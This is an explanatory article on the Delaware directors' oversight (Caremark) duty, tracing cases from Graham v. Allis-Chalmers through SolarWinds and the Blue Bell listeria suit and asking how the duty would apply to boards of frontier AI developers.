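# Directors' duty to oversee mission-critical risks, and how it applies to AI

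## The oversight duty and its origins, 1963 to 2006

Directors of a Delaware company must try in good faith to set up a way for the board to monitor the company's central risks, and they must respond to clear warnings that reach them. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about payments to doctors. A director who breaches it can personally owe the company damages, although courts routinely dismissed these suits for most of the doctrine's history.

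Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have said publicly that AI systems such as theirs could kill people on a very large scale, either through misuse or by acting outside human control. Their directors have the legal authority to delay or stop a product, and the oversight duty governs what they must know about the risk and what happens to them if they choose not to find out. The duty grew out of cases about price-fixing among makers of electrical equipment, suspected kickbacks in health care, and a Ponzi scheme that ran through a bank branch in Tennessee. Shapira (2025) points out in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that shareholders now also bring oversight suits over matters such as product safety and data privacy, which corporate lawyers used to leave to other regulators.

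### What a board does, and whose law governs it

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, and Delaware's corporate statute places the business under the board's direction. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who manage the company from day to day. At a large company, most directors are outsiders with careers elsewhere, and they meet perhaps once a month or less. The law requires the board's approval only for the biggest steps, such as a merger or the choice and pay of the chief executive. Employees do nearly everything else without the board hearing of it. The oversight duty concerns what directors must do about conduct they do not see.

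Directors' duties in the United States are set mostly by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if it operates elsewhere. For large companies that state is usually Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 2.28 million legal entities there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. The companies in the three cases that developed the oversight duty had their headquarters in Wisconsin, Illinois and Alabama, but Delaware judges decided all three cases. These disputes go first to the state's Court of Chancery, where a judge (the chancellor or a vice chancellor) decides them without a jury. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

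Directors owe two fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage something on behalf of others. *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* (Aneiros and Woody, 2022) describes the duty of care as an obligation to use reasonable skill and diligence in making business decisions, and the duty of loyalty as an obligation to put the company's interests ahead of one's own. For example, a director could breach the duty of care by voting on a contract without reading it, and the duty of loyalty by selling the company land at an inflated price.

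The business judgment rule makes the duty of care much less demanding in practice. Courts presume that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis, and don't second-guess the result. If directors study a new drug, hear from experts and stake the company on it, they owe nothing when the drug fails. Even a "stupid" decision is safe if the process behind it was rational or honest, according to Chancellor William Allen in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the opinion that gave the oversight duty its other name. Allen argued that the rule serves shareholders, who can tolerate risk-taking at each company because they can spread their money across many. Directors who had to pay for failed projects out of their own savings would always choose the cautious project. Allen also doubted that judges and juries were equipped to evaluate business decisions after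 the fact, and added that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors.

When directors breach a duty, the injured party is usually the company itself. The directors decide whether the company sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. A shareholder can therefore bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that the board could not decide the matter impartially, and many cases end at this stage. Aneiros and Woody dwell on an odd consequence of this arrangement. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed everyone on board, shareholders brought the oversight suit, alleging an injury to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to use other branches of law. The same would be true for the victims of an AI system.

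### No duty to look without cause for suspicion

The first leading case on oversight, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), arose from a criminal conspiracy. Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment, employed more than 31,000 people and sold over $500 million of goods a year. According to Justice Wolcott's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court, some of its employees conspired with rival manufacturers from 1956 onward to fix prices and rig bids to private utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees pleaded guilty to antitrust charges. Prosecutors charged no director, and the federal government acknowledged that it had found no evidence to convict one. Shareholders then sued the directors to recover what the conspiracy had cost the company.

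Allis-Chalmers's structure made it believable that the directors did not know of the conspiracy. The company left each decision to the lowest level of management that could handle it, so department managers ordinarily set the prices of their own products. The fourteen directors met every month except October, usually for several hours. They reviewed financial data and yearly profit goals and sometimes discussed general price levels, but they left the pricing of individual turbines to others. The plaintiffs first alleged that the directors knew of the conspiracy, or at least knew facts that should have alerted them, but testimony produced no evidence of either. The plaintiffs then argued more broadly that the directors were liable because they had never set up any system to catch antitrust violations.

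The plaintiffs also argued that federal decrees from 1937 had put the board on notice. Allis-Chalmers and nine other companies had consented to those decrees, which barred them from agreeing on uniform prices for condensers and turbine generators. But none of the directors had been a director or officer in 1937, and only three had ever learned of the decrees. Those three had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the decrees forbade and had consented only to avoid the expense of litigation. The court accepted this and concluded that the decrees were "notice of nothing." It was generous to let the private conclusions of three directors settle what the decrees had meant, given that the company's employees were fixing prices two decades later.

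The court sided with the directors on the main question. Until something made them suspicious, they could rely on the honesty of their subordinates and had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing." The court relied heavily on the company's size. Its directors could not know all of its more than 30,000 employees and had to confine themselves to broad policy, working from summaries and reports that a Delaware statute entitled them to rely on. Wolcott also disliked the alternative, a rule that would make directors treat every employee as a potential criminal.

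The court did leave directors liable for recklessly trusting an obviously untrustworthy employee, neglecting the job in a cavalier way, or ignoring obvious danger signs "either willfully or through inattention." In 1963, then, a director could owe damages for mere inattention to an obvious warning, which is no longer true. The Allis-Chalmers directors avoided liability because they acted once warnings appeared. Newspapers reported in the summer of 1959 that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power utility, wanted an investigation of identical bids. One director looked into it and found nothing. After grand jury subpoenas arrived in November, the company's lawyers investigated further. By February 1960 the board had issued an antitrust policy, and the lawyers had begun meeting with employees across the parts of the business exposed to antitrust risk.

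The shareholders also complained that they could not prove what the directors knew because the trial judge had denied them the company's papers. The Supreme Court upheld the denial and called the request a fishing expedition. Anyone who sues over a board's ignorance needs to know what the board was told, and in 1963 the company could withhold most of that information. Getting this evidence remained a problem for later plaintiffs.

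### Damages for carelessness, and the statute that took them away

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company without making an informed business judgment, even though the price was well above the market's. Trans Union, a holding company that earned most of its money by leasing railcars, had agreed to sell itself for $55 a share, about 48 percent above the latest closing price. According to Justice Horsey's opinion, the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, proposed that price to the buyer himself and then called a board meeting for noon the next day without saying what it was about. The directors heard him speak for twenty minutes and approved the sale after about two hours in all. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera, before he or any other director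 had read it.

The Delaware legislature responded the following year with section 102(b)(7) of the corporate statute. It lets a company include a clause in its charter, or founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Lawyers call this exculpation. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or conduct that is not in good faith. Most large companies adopted one, according to Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, a teaching edition of a later case. So by the early 1990s, a shareholder seeking damages from directors for failing to watch the company faced two obstacles. *Graham* suggested that directors had no duty to watch until something aroused their suspicion. If they did have one, and it was a duty of care, the charter would probably excuse them from paying.

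### A duty to have a reporting system

Caremark International provided treatments such as infusion therapy and growth hormone to patients outside hospitals. It had about 7,000 employees in ninety branches. Much of its revenue came from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. Federal law barred health care providers from paying anyone for referrals of patients covered by those programs. Caremark had consulting agreements with doctors and gave them research grants, and some of these doctors prescribed its products. Such contracts were lawful in themselves, but it was hard to tell when a fee for advice became a kickback, and there were few court decisions on the question.

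In August 1994 a federal grand jury in Minnesota indicted Caremark, alleging that a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million between 1986 and 1993 in return for distributing a growth hormone that Caremark marketed, some of it under a consulting agreement for which he did almost no consulting. A second indictment, in Ohio, concerned another doctor and $134,600. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, including $98.5 million to private insurers. No senior officer or director faced charges. The first derivative complaint is dated one day after the Minnesota indictment.

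In 1996, Allen reviewed a proposed settlement of that litigation. The directors would pay nothing, and the parties had dropped an early proposal that directors who were also officers give up stock options. The company promised not to pay for referrals, to have the full board discuss changes in health care regulation twice a year, and to create a compliance and ethics committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. Allen called the benefits very modest but approved the settlement because the claims the shareholders were giving up were extremely weak.

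The opinion contains the most famous statement of the oversight duty, but because it arose from a settlement, there is a limit to how much it can prove. There was no trial, Allen decided no disputed fact, and no director was found liable. Both sides wanted the settlement, so nobody in the courtroom had a reason to argue against it. As a lower-court judge, Allen also could not overrule *Graham*. He could only read that decision narrowly and predict what the Supreme Court would say if the question came up again.

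Allen distinguished two ways in which a board can cost a company money. It can make a bad decision, which the business judgment rule protects, or it can fail to consider something that then causes a loss, which leaves no judgment for the rule to protect. *Graham* was a case of the second kind. Allen read it to mean only that directors and senior officers do nothing wrong by assuming that employees are honest, so long as they have no grounds to suspect deception. He did not think it allowed a board to operate without any system for bringing it information.

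Allen gave three reasons for thinking that the Supreme Court would agree. First, its takeover decisions, beginning with *Van Gorkom*, had shown that it took the board's role seriously. Second, directors need timely information to carry out the supervisory role that the statute gives them. Third, in 1991 the United States Sentencing Commission had adopted guidelines for sentencing organizations, which often raised penalties enormously but reduced them for companies with programs to detect, report and correct violations. Allen thought that no rational director acting in good faith could ignore these guidelines.

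These reasons are not equally strong. The point about information was just as true in 1963, when the Supreme Court found no fault with a board that worked from summaries. The sentencing guidelines, however, were new, and under them a company without a compliance program could expect to pay more for the same crime. A board that neglected compliance was therefore failing to protect the company's money, which is clearly a matter for corporate law.

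The duty was modest. Directors had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had an information and reporting system they considered adequate. How detailed the system should be was a matter for their business judgment. It did not have to catch everything, since no system could, and directors did not have to know the details of every operation. They could be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight." Allen's example was an utter failure even to attempt a reasonable system.

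Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. The directors in such a case have taken nothing for themselves, and they may never have met the employees who broke the law. A plaintiff would have to show that the directors knew or should have known of violations and made no good-faith effort to stop them. The plaintiff would also have to prove causation, but even a good system lets some violations through, so the loss might have happened anyway. Allen thought this difficulty benefited shareholders, because a high standard for liability made qualified people more willing to serve on boards. He believed that the duty would still spur them to do the job honestly.

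Caremark's own directors easily met this standard. Since 1989 the company and its predecessor had kept a guide to contracts with doctors that prohibited payment for referrals, and lawyers usually reviewed it every year. In February 1993 the auditor Price Waterhouse reported that it saw no material weakness in the company's controls. By that summer the company had an ethics manual and a confidential telephone line for reporting illegal conduct. Experts had told the board that the company's practices were open to challenge but lawful. Yet if the indictment was right, the payments to the Minneapolis doctor continued through 1993, with all of these measures in place. Allen did not think this mattered, because the system appeared to be a good-faith attempt to stay informed, and the amount the company eventually paid did not show whether the directors had made that attempt honestly.

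Allen analyzed the claim as a breach of the duty of care, but the test he set for it was a lack of good faith. Caremark had an exculpation clause, and its directors had argued that the clause alone was a ground for dismissal. Allen acknowledged in a footnote that such clauses might matter but did not resolve the issue.

### From care to loyalty

The Delaware Supreme Court resolved that remaining issue in 2006, in two steps. It first had to define bad faith. In *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, a suit over Disney's hiring of Michael Ovitz as president and the severance he received when he left, the court sorted the possible kinds of fault by state of mind. Everyone agreed that a director who means to harm the company acts in bad faith. The court held that a director who is grossly negligent, with no ill intent, does not. It reasoned that treating gross negligence as bad faith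 would make two statutory protections worthless. The legislature had allowed companies to exculpate directors for failures of care and to reimburse them for the resulting liability, but had withheld both protections from conduct that was not in good faith.

The Delaware Supreme Court described a case between these extremes, in which a director knows of a duty to act and deliberately does not act. Such a director may have no wish to hurt the company and no money at stake, but the court held that conscious disregard of one's responsibilities is bad faith and that exculpation does not cover it. The court also gave intentional violation of positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, as an example of bad faith.

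The second step came that November, in a case about AmSouth, a bank with some 600 branches in six southeastern states. In 2000, Louis Hamric and Victor Nance asked a Tennessee branch to set up custodial accounts for people who, they told the branch, were investing in the construction of medical clinics overseas. It was a Ponzi scheme, and Nance had drawn more than forty of his own clients into it. The scheme collapsed in March 2002, when the monthly interest payments stopped. Federal law requires a bank to file a report when it suspects that a transaction involves illegal funds. At least one AmSouth employee had suspected Hamric in 2000, but the bank did not file its reports in time. It paid a $40 million fine and $10 million in civil penalties.

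Two shareholders, William and Sandra Stone, sued the directors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Justice Holland noted for the Supreme Court that the Stones conceded there had been no red flags, meaning warnings to the board clear enough to make inaction suspicious. They argued instead that the directors had never set up the monitoring that the law required. But their complaint relied on a report that the accounting firm KPMG had written for the regulators after the scandal, and the report described a good deal of monitoring: an officer responsible for money-laundering rules since 1998, a compliance department of nineteen people, an oversight committee, annual presentations to the board and quarterly reviews by one of the board's committees. The directors had also approved an amended policy in July 2003, four months before they learned of the criminal investigation.

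FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, had determined that AmSouth's compliance program lacked adequate oversight by the board and management. The Court of Chancery accepted that the internal controls were inadequate and that information had not been reaching the directors. The directors still won in both courts. Justice Holland wrote that the plaintiffs had tried "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith." A board can fail a regulator's test of whether its program is good enough and still win an oversight case in Delaware, where the court asks whether the directors honestly tried to have one.

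Holland then restated *Caremark* in the form that courts have used ever since. There are two branches:

- Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls."
- Having such a system, they also breach it if they "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations" and so kept themselves from learning of risks or problems that needed their attention.

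On either branch, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew that they were not doing their job.

The opinion also moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. Holland reasoned that directors cannot be loyal to a company unless they honestly believe their conduct serves it, and a director who knowingly neglects the job has no such belief. Loyalty therefore covers good faith as well as conflicts of interest. Because an oversight claim always requires proof of bad faith, a director who loses one has been disloyal, even without any personal gain.

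If the oversight duty had stayed within the duty of care, the charter clauses that most large companies adopted after *Van Gorkom* would have eliminated damages for breaching it. Because it is now part of the duty of loyalty, those clauses don't cover it, and the company may not reimburse a director for the liability. But the reclassification also requires plaintiffs to prove more. Under *Graham*, a director would have been liable for missing obvious danger signs through inattention, and Allen still wrote of violations that directors "should have known" about. After *Stone*, neither is enough to establish liability. The court therefore expanded what boards must do, since they can no longer wait for suspicion to arise, but reduced the number of directors who will be held liable for failing to do it.

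Proving a guilty state of mind is hard in practice. As Shapira observes, directors rarely admit to not having tried, so judges have to infer what they were thinking from what they did and from the circumstances in which they did it. A board that never once discussed its most dangerous product may have been lazy, or may have preferred not to know, and the minutes will look much the same. For years after *Stone* courts mostly gave directors the benefit of that doubt, and many lawyers and scholars wrote the doctrine off as irrelevant. Everything turns on which kind of fault a judge is willing to infer:

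| Kind of fault | State of mind | Boardroom example | Result in Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The director tried but fell short of ordinary care | The board discusses a safety policy with its lawyers and approves it, but misses a gap that a more careful reader would have caught | No damages, because courts require at least gross negligence for a breach of the duty of care |
| Gross negligence | The director fell far short of ordinary care, without meaning to neglect the job | The board approves the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, and nobody has read the contract | Breach of the duty of care; the director owes damages only if the charter has no exculpation clause |
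| Bad faith | The director knew of a duty to act and chose to disregard it | Directors know that they must have a way of hearing about safety failures, know that they have none, and leave things as they are | Breach of the duty of loyalty; exculpation does not protect the director |

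## Legal violations and business risks, 2009 to 2023

Delaware courts enforce the oversight duty when a board fails to monitor whether the company obeys the law. They have never held directors liable under it solely for failing to monitor a business risk, the term lawyers use for a danger that involves no legal violation. How the duty applies to AI depends largely on this distinction, because a company could release an AI system that endangers people without violating any statute.

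In *Caremark*, Allen wrote that a board needs information about both the company's compliance with law and its business performance, and the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed his wording in *Stone*. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) traces how the part about business performance lost its force, starting with a case from the 2008 financial crisis.

### Citigroup's subprime losses

By late 2007, Citigroup had about $55 billion tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Most of the exposure came from collateralized debt obligations. To create these, the bank pooled mortgage-backed and other securities and divided the income into slices, with the safest slices paid first. The safest slices made up $43 billion of its exposure. Citigroup had also promised some buyers that they could sell their slices back at the original price, so it could still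 lose money on securities it had already sold. House prices fell, and in January 2008 the bank announced $18.1 billion of write-downs for a single quarter.

Shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for ignoring red flags. The warnings they listed included a 2005 newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the lender Ameriquest's closing of 229 offices in 2006, the bankruptcies of other subprime lenders, and rating agencies' downgrades of mortgage bonds in July 2007. Chandler (2009) pointed out in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* that these were mostly public documents about a worsening market, and that none of them alerted the board to misconduct at Citigroup.

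The bank also had a system for monitoring risk. A board committee was responsible for discussing major credit, market and liquidity exposures with management, and it met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The shareholders argued that the committee's members were financial experts who should have seen more, and that the directors should have been on guard because Citigroup had earlier paid about $120 million over transactions that helped Enron, an energy company, hide its finances. Chandler, then the head of the Court of Chancery, rejected both arguments because experts face the same standard of liability as other directors, and the Enron affair had nothing to do with subprime mortgages.

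Chandler dismissed the oversight claims mainly because he thought ruling on them would require the court to do the board's job. Companies earn returns by taking risks, and deciding how much risk to accept for how much return is the core of business judgment. After a loss, a court can hardly tell whether the decision was unwise or just unlucky. A bank that accepts a 1 percent chance of ruin for a high yield may have chosen sensibly and still be ruined. Chandler also noted that if directors were liable for failing to foresee the crash, shareholders could just as well sue them for failing to profit from it.

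Chandler contrasted the case with one against leaders of the insurer AIG, which the same court had let proceed two weeks earlier. The AIG shareholders had alleged pervasive fraud by top managers. He wrote that directors must have systems that would alert them to fraud or crime inside the company, but that a duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different."

The result was right on these facts, because the shareholders identified no defect in the committee's work and inferred poor oversight from the size of the loss. But as Bubb and Cohen argue, Chandler could have dismissed the suit for that reason alone, without separating business risk from legal risk. He also did not rule out every claim over business risk, and allowed that a plaintiff might succeed "under some set of facts."

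Lawyers disagreed about whether the decision left directors any duty to oversee business risk. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), from the firm that had represented Citigroup, said the decision was the first to acknowledge such a duty but made it almost impossible to enforce. In October 2011, however, in a suit by Goldman Sachs shareholders, the court wrote that it had "not definitively stated" whether directors must monitor business risk at all.

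### Massey Energy and profitable lawbreaking

In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Massey had a history of poor safety practices, and at least one government investigation blamed the company for the explosion, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011). Alpha Natural Resources then agreed to acquire Massey, and shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to halt the merger. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused, but he found that the shareholders had probably stated an oversight claim over Massey's compliance with federal mine safety rules, according to Delaware Business Court Insider (2011).

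When the shareholders' claim returned to court years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed in *In re Massey Energy* that the detailed allegations would support an oversight suit. But it dismissed the claim before trial because shareholders who give up their shares in a merger normally lose the right to sue on the company's behalf.

Strine's opinion is best known for a separate rule that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law." Bubb and Cohen call this the duty of obedience and trace it to the corporate statute, which lets people form a corporation only for lawful business. The duty covers directors who know the company is breaking the law and let it continue.

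Suppose a mining company could save $10 million by skipping legally required ventilation work, and expects to pay $2 million in fines. A board that knowingly chose the fines would be disloyal even if shareholders came out ahead. The business judgment rule does not protect that choice, whether or not the violated law is central to the business. In a 2012 case about a drug company's off-label sales, a judge inferred conscious wrongdoing because the board had treated the law as a risk to manage instead of a limit to respect. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed that decision on other grounds.

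Bubb and Cohen argue that a fine is rarely an estimate of the damage, so the company in the example has not necessarily paid for the harm it caused, as an economist might claim. Legislatures forbid conduct when they can describe the right behavior more easily than they can put a dollar figure on the harm. A company that compares the fine with its savings is therefore using a number that was not meant to measure the danger to miners.

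The rule is less certain when a company disputes that it is breaking the law. Claire Hill's *What Should Caremark Encompass?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites Uber and Airbnb as companies whose strategy was to challenge existing law, and notes that no court has tested how the oversight duty applies to them.

### The Marriott and SolarWinds cyberattacks

The financial crisis cases concerned bets that lost money. Cyberattacks tested the distinction between business risks and legal violations in a different way, because security failures also harm customers, and few directors would say they had accepted such failures in pursuit of a return.

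In the fall of 2018, Marriott discovered a breach of the reservation databases of Starwood, a hotel group, according to Potter Anderson's *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson*. The attack exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the shareholders' suit in October 2021. She found that the board had made a "flawed effort" to deal with the security risks rather than deliberately doing nothing, according to Hogan Lovells' *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson*. The shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let Marriott violate any law. Will accepted that cybersecurity was an increasingly important part of a board's work, but stressed that Marriott was the victim of a hacker's crime.

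SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer systems. Its main product, Orion, needs access to the customer's network. Shareholders alleged that Russian hackers entered the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in updates that customers installed. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds learned of the attack in December 2020, and its shares fell almost 40 percent after it told the public.

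In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock took the shareholders' factual allegations as true. They alleged that two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. In a February 2019 briefing to one of them, management emphasized how serious the risk was and reported that the company had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018. That committee added cybersecurity to its charter two months later. It planned another discussion, apparently for January 2020, but never held it. In the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, and neither committee reported to it on the subject.

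Two warnings about security at SolarWinds apparently never reached the directors. The company had been using the password "solarwinds123" since 2017 when an outsider emailed its technology staff about it in November 2019. A security strategist had also presented a list of failings to executives in 2017 and later resigned, complaining that they had not made the changes he wanted. The shareholders did not allege that anyone told the board about either warning.

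Glasscock dismissed the suit. The directors had never heard of the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith, and he regarded the February briefing as an example of oversight, not a red flag. The board had not utterly failed to set up a reporting system, since it had two genuine committees. The committees' failure to report to the full board was poor practice, but he could not infer from it that the directors were deliberately neglecting their duties. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023, in an order by Justice Valihura under the same case name.

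Under this reasoning, boards benefit when their companies are poor at passing bad news upward, because the directors will have ignored fewer red flags. The requirement to have a reporting system is supposed to prevent this, but at SolarWinds one briefing and two committee charters were enough to satisfy the requirement.

The lack of a binding rule also weakened the shareholders' case. Federal securities regulators' 2018 guidance covered what companies should disclose about cybersecurity, not how they should protect their systems. Nobody claimed that the New York Stock Exchange's published guide was binding. Glasscock found no credible allegation that SolarWinds had violated positive law.

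He nevertheless called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers, the term courts had adopted after the 2019 Blue Bell ice cream decision for risks so central that the board itself must monitor them. Because the shareholders had not shown bad faith, he did not decide whether directors can be liable for neglecting such a risk when no law regulates it. He could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which bad faith toward a business risk led to liability, but he doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board.

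### Should the line stay where it is?

Chandler's arguments about hindsight and expertise remain the usual defense of the distinction between legal violations and business risks. Bubb and Cohen, who want to change the law, offer a further explanation, which is that a court must identify an obligation before it can find that directors knowingly disregarded it. A mine safety rule creates such an obligation, but no comparable rule limits how many mortgages a bank may hold. The same is true of warnings, because a board can choose not to respond when it hears of a business danger but must respond in some way when it hears of lawbreaking. In 2023 Will applied this reasoning to ProAssurance, an insurer, and dismissed a suit because all the alleged red flags concerned business risks.

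These arguments are much stronger for boards that weighed a risk than for boards that never looked at it. A judge does not have to decide how much of a danger was acceptable to ask whether directors ever received a report on it. As Allen recognized in *Caremark*, the business judgment rule does not protect a board that never considered a risk, because the board made no decision. Shareholders can limit their losses by investing in many companies, but this does not protect customers from being killed by a product.

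Two companies could sell products with the same lethal defect, one in an industry with safety regulations and the other in an industry so new that no legislature has acted. If neither board ever asks about safety, the directors are equally indifferent to whether people die, but under current law only the first board faces a serious threat of liability. The distinction between legal violations and business risks therefore gives directors the least reason to monitor safety in industries where regulators aren't monitoring it either.

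Hill, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that the duty should cover possible harm to third parties if that harm would significantly damage the company, even when nothing illegal has happened. She observes that the most successful oversight suits, over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream and Boeing's crashes, involved vivid injuries to outsiders, and that the damage to each company's reputation and finances was arguably at least as bad as its legal trouble.

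Hill anticipates the objection that widening the duty would discourage risk-taking, and gives three replies. First, the duty concerns process, so directors who follow a good process are safe, and a good process already looks beyond illegality. Second, companies are also expected to consider ethics under many other rules and norms. The American Law Institute, for instance, counts losses from ignoring a company's own ethical standards as a compliance risk. Third, Delaware judges have long used their opinions to tell directors how to behave without making them pay, and a wider duty could work largely in that way.

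The evidence for Hill's theory is weaker than it looks, because Blue Bell and Boeing were also subject to safety regulation. Bubb and Cohen found that every suit over a missing reporting system that survived a motion to dismiss involved legal compliance, so it is unclear whether judges were responding to the deaths or to the laws. One of Hill's examples also stretches the idea of oversight. After a woman died of an allergic reaction at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex, Disney first argued that her husband had to take his claim to arbitration because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Hill thinks that failing to weigh the pros and cons of dropping that argument could fall within the wider duty, but this was a choice about litigation tactics, not a hidden danger. Her better example is Goldman Sachs, which before the financial crisis offered its sales staff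 large rewards for selling securities it knew were low quality. Directors could have asked about those rewards without predicting the market.

Bubb and Cohen would instead create two duties. They would return the monitoring of business risk to the duty of care, so gross negligence would be enough for a breach, but exculpation clauses would still protect directors from damages. They argue that the change would matter because lawyers advise boards on what the law requires, even when nobody can collect damages for a breach. The change would add little deterrence for a director who cares only about personal liability.

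### Applying the line

Under current law, the outcome of most of these disputes depends on whether a binding rule applied to the company, whether the board knew of a breach, and whether that breach caused the harm.

Shareholders of Citigroup and SolarWinds failed because they could not point to a violation of positive law, meaning binding legal rules. Guidance, industry standards and a company's own promises do not count. Massey, by contrast, was subject to federal mine safety rules.

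Knowledge usually means that a warning of illegality reached the directors. But if the law concerns a risk central to the business and the board made no good-faith effort to set up any system to monitor that risk, a court can infer bad faith from that failure alone. For less central legal risks, shareholders need further evidence that the neglect was deliberate.

The harm must also be connected to the company's own violation and the board's failure to deal with it. The government's findings about the Upper Big Branch explosion helped establish that connection, while the involvement of hackers made it harder to establish at Marriott and SolarWinds. In March 2026, Will dismissed a suit over the investment bank B. Riley's deal with Brian Kahn, a businessman later implicated in a fraud. The bank wrote off about $490 million, but the alleged fraud had taken place at an outside company. Will wrote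 in *Marchner v. Riley* that shareholders must show that directors consciously disregarded evidence of lawbreaking "within the corporation."

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the board never asks for the results before the company releases it, and someone outside the company then uses the model in an attack. If no law restricts the release, a shareholder suit would probably fail because the company broke no binding rule, unless a court accepted this as the kind of extreme case in which Glasscock could imagine liability. If an AI safety statute forbids the release, the shareholders would still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith and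 connect the outsider's attack to the violation.

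## The Blue Bell listeria case, 2015 to 2026

Blue Bell Creameries, of Brenham, Texas, sold almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products were contaminated with listeria, a bacterium, and three customers died. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors, alleging that they had no way of hearing about food safety, and in June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. That decision made it easier for oversight claims to survive a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). In February and March 2026, the suit became the first oversight case to go through a complete trial in the Court of Chancery. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook had not ruled as of August 17, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026).

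### Warnings that stopped with management

The Kruse family had run Blue Bell since 1919. Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and chairman of the board in 2014. He and his cousin Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, were responsible for plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama.

Leo Strine, the judge in the Massey case, was Delaware's chief justice by the time Marchand's appeal arrived. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) took the facts from Marchand's complaint and the board minutes it drew on, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true. The account of the outbreak below is therefore Marchand's, and the directors later disputed parts of it.

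In July 2009 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation at the Texas plant dripping into empty cartons and onto wafers for ice cream sandwiches. Kruse assured them that the company took condensation seriously. FDA inspectors returned in May 2010, found another drip and a spider in its web near the ingredients, and cited ten violations. Alabama's health department found problems at the company's plant there every year from 2010 to 2014, and in 2012 inspectors in Oklahoma faulted the plant in that state for failing to guard against contamination.

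Blue Bell's own tests found worse problems. Five tests were positive for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, some of them on consecutive samples, which suggested that the company's cleaning was not getting rid of the bacteria. In April 2014, three tests also found coliform far above the legal limits. Coliform bacteria are usually harmless, but high levels can indicate poor sanitation.

Almost none of this appears in the board's minutes. The directors met on January 29, 2014. An outside laboratory had first reported a presumptive positive for listeria at the Oklahoma plant nine days earlier and had reported a second five days earlier, but the minutes record no discussion of either result. The April minutes mention a brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state's environmental regulator. In September Bridges told the board that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.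 According to Marchand, that remark was the only mention of food safety at a board meeting until the company had to recall products. Kruse chaired the board for part of this period, but Strine treated what Kruse knew as management's knowledge, which the other directors did not share.

On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials notified Blue Bell that samples of its products had tested positive for listeria. The board met six days later and, according to its minutes, did not discuss the results. Blue Bell began a limited recall on February 23, and two days later Bridges told the directors that the FDA was working with Texas inspectors on it. The directors left the response to management and did not meet more often. On March 25, two days after a second recall, they passed a resolution expressing support for Kruse, management and the employees. On April 20 the company recalled all its products.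 Eight adults in Kansas and Texas had fallen ill, and three of those in Kansas died.

Blue Bell shut down all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran short of cash. Moo Partners, an investment fund, gave it a $125 million credit facility and bought a $100 million warrant, which gave the fund the right to acquire 42 percent of the company. The fund also got a board seat with a third of the board's votes. Existing shareholders therefore lost part of their stake, in addition to the value they had lost because of the outbreak.

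### The dismissal and the reversal

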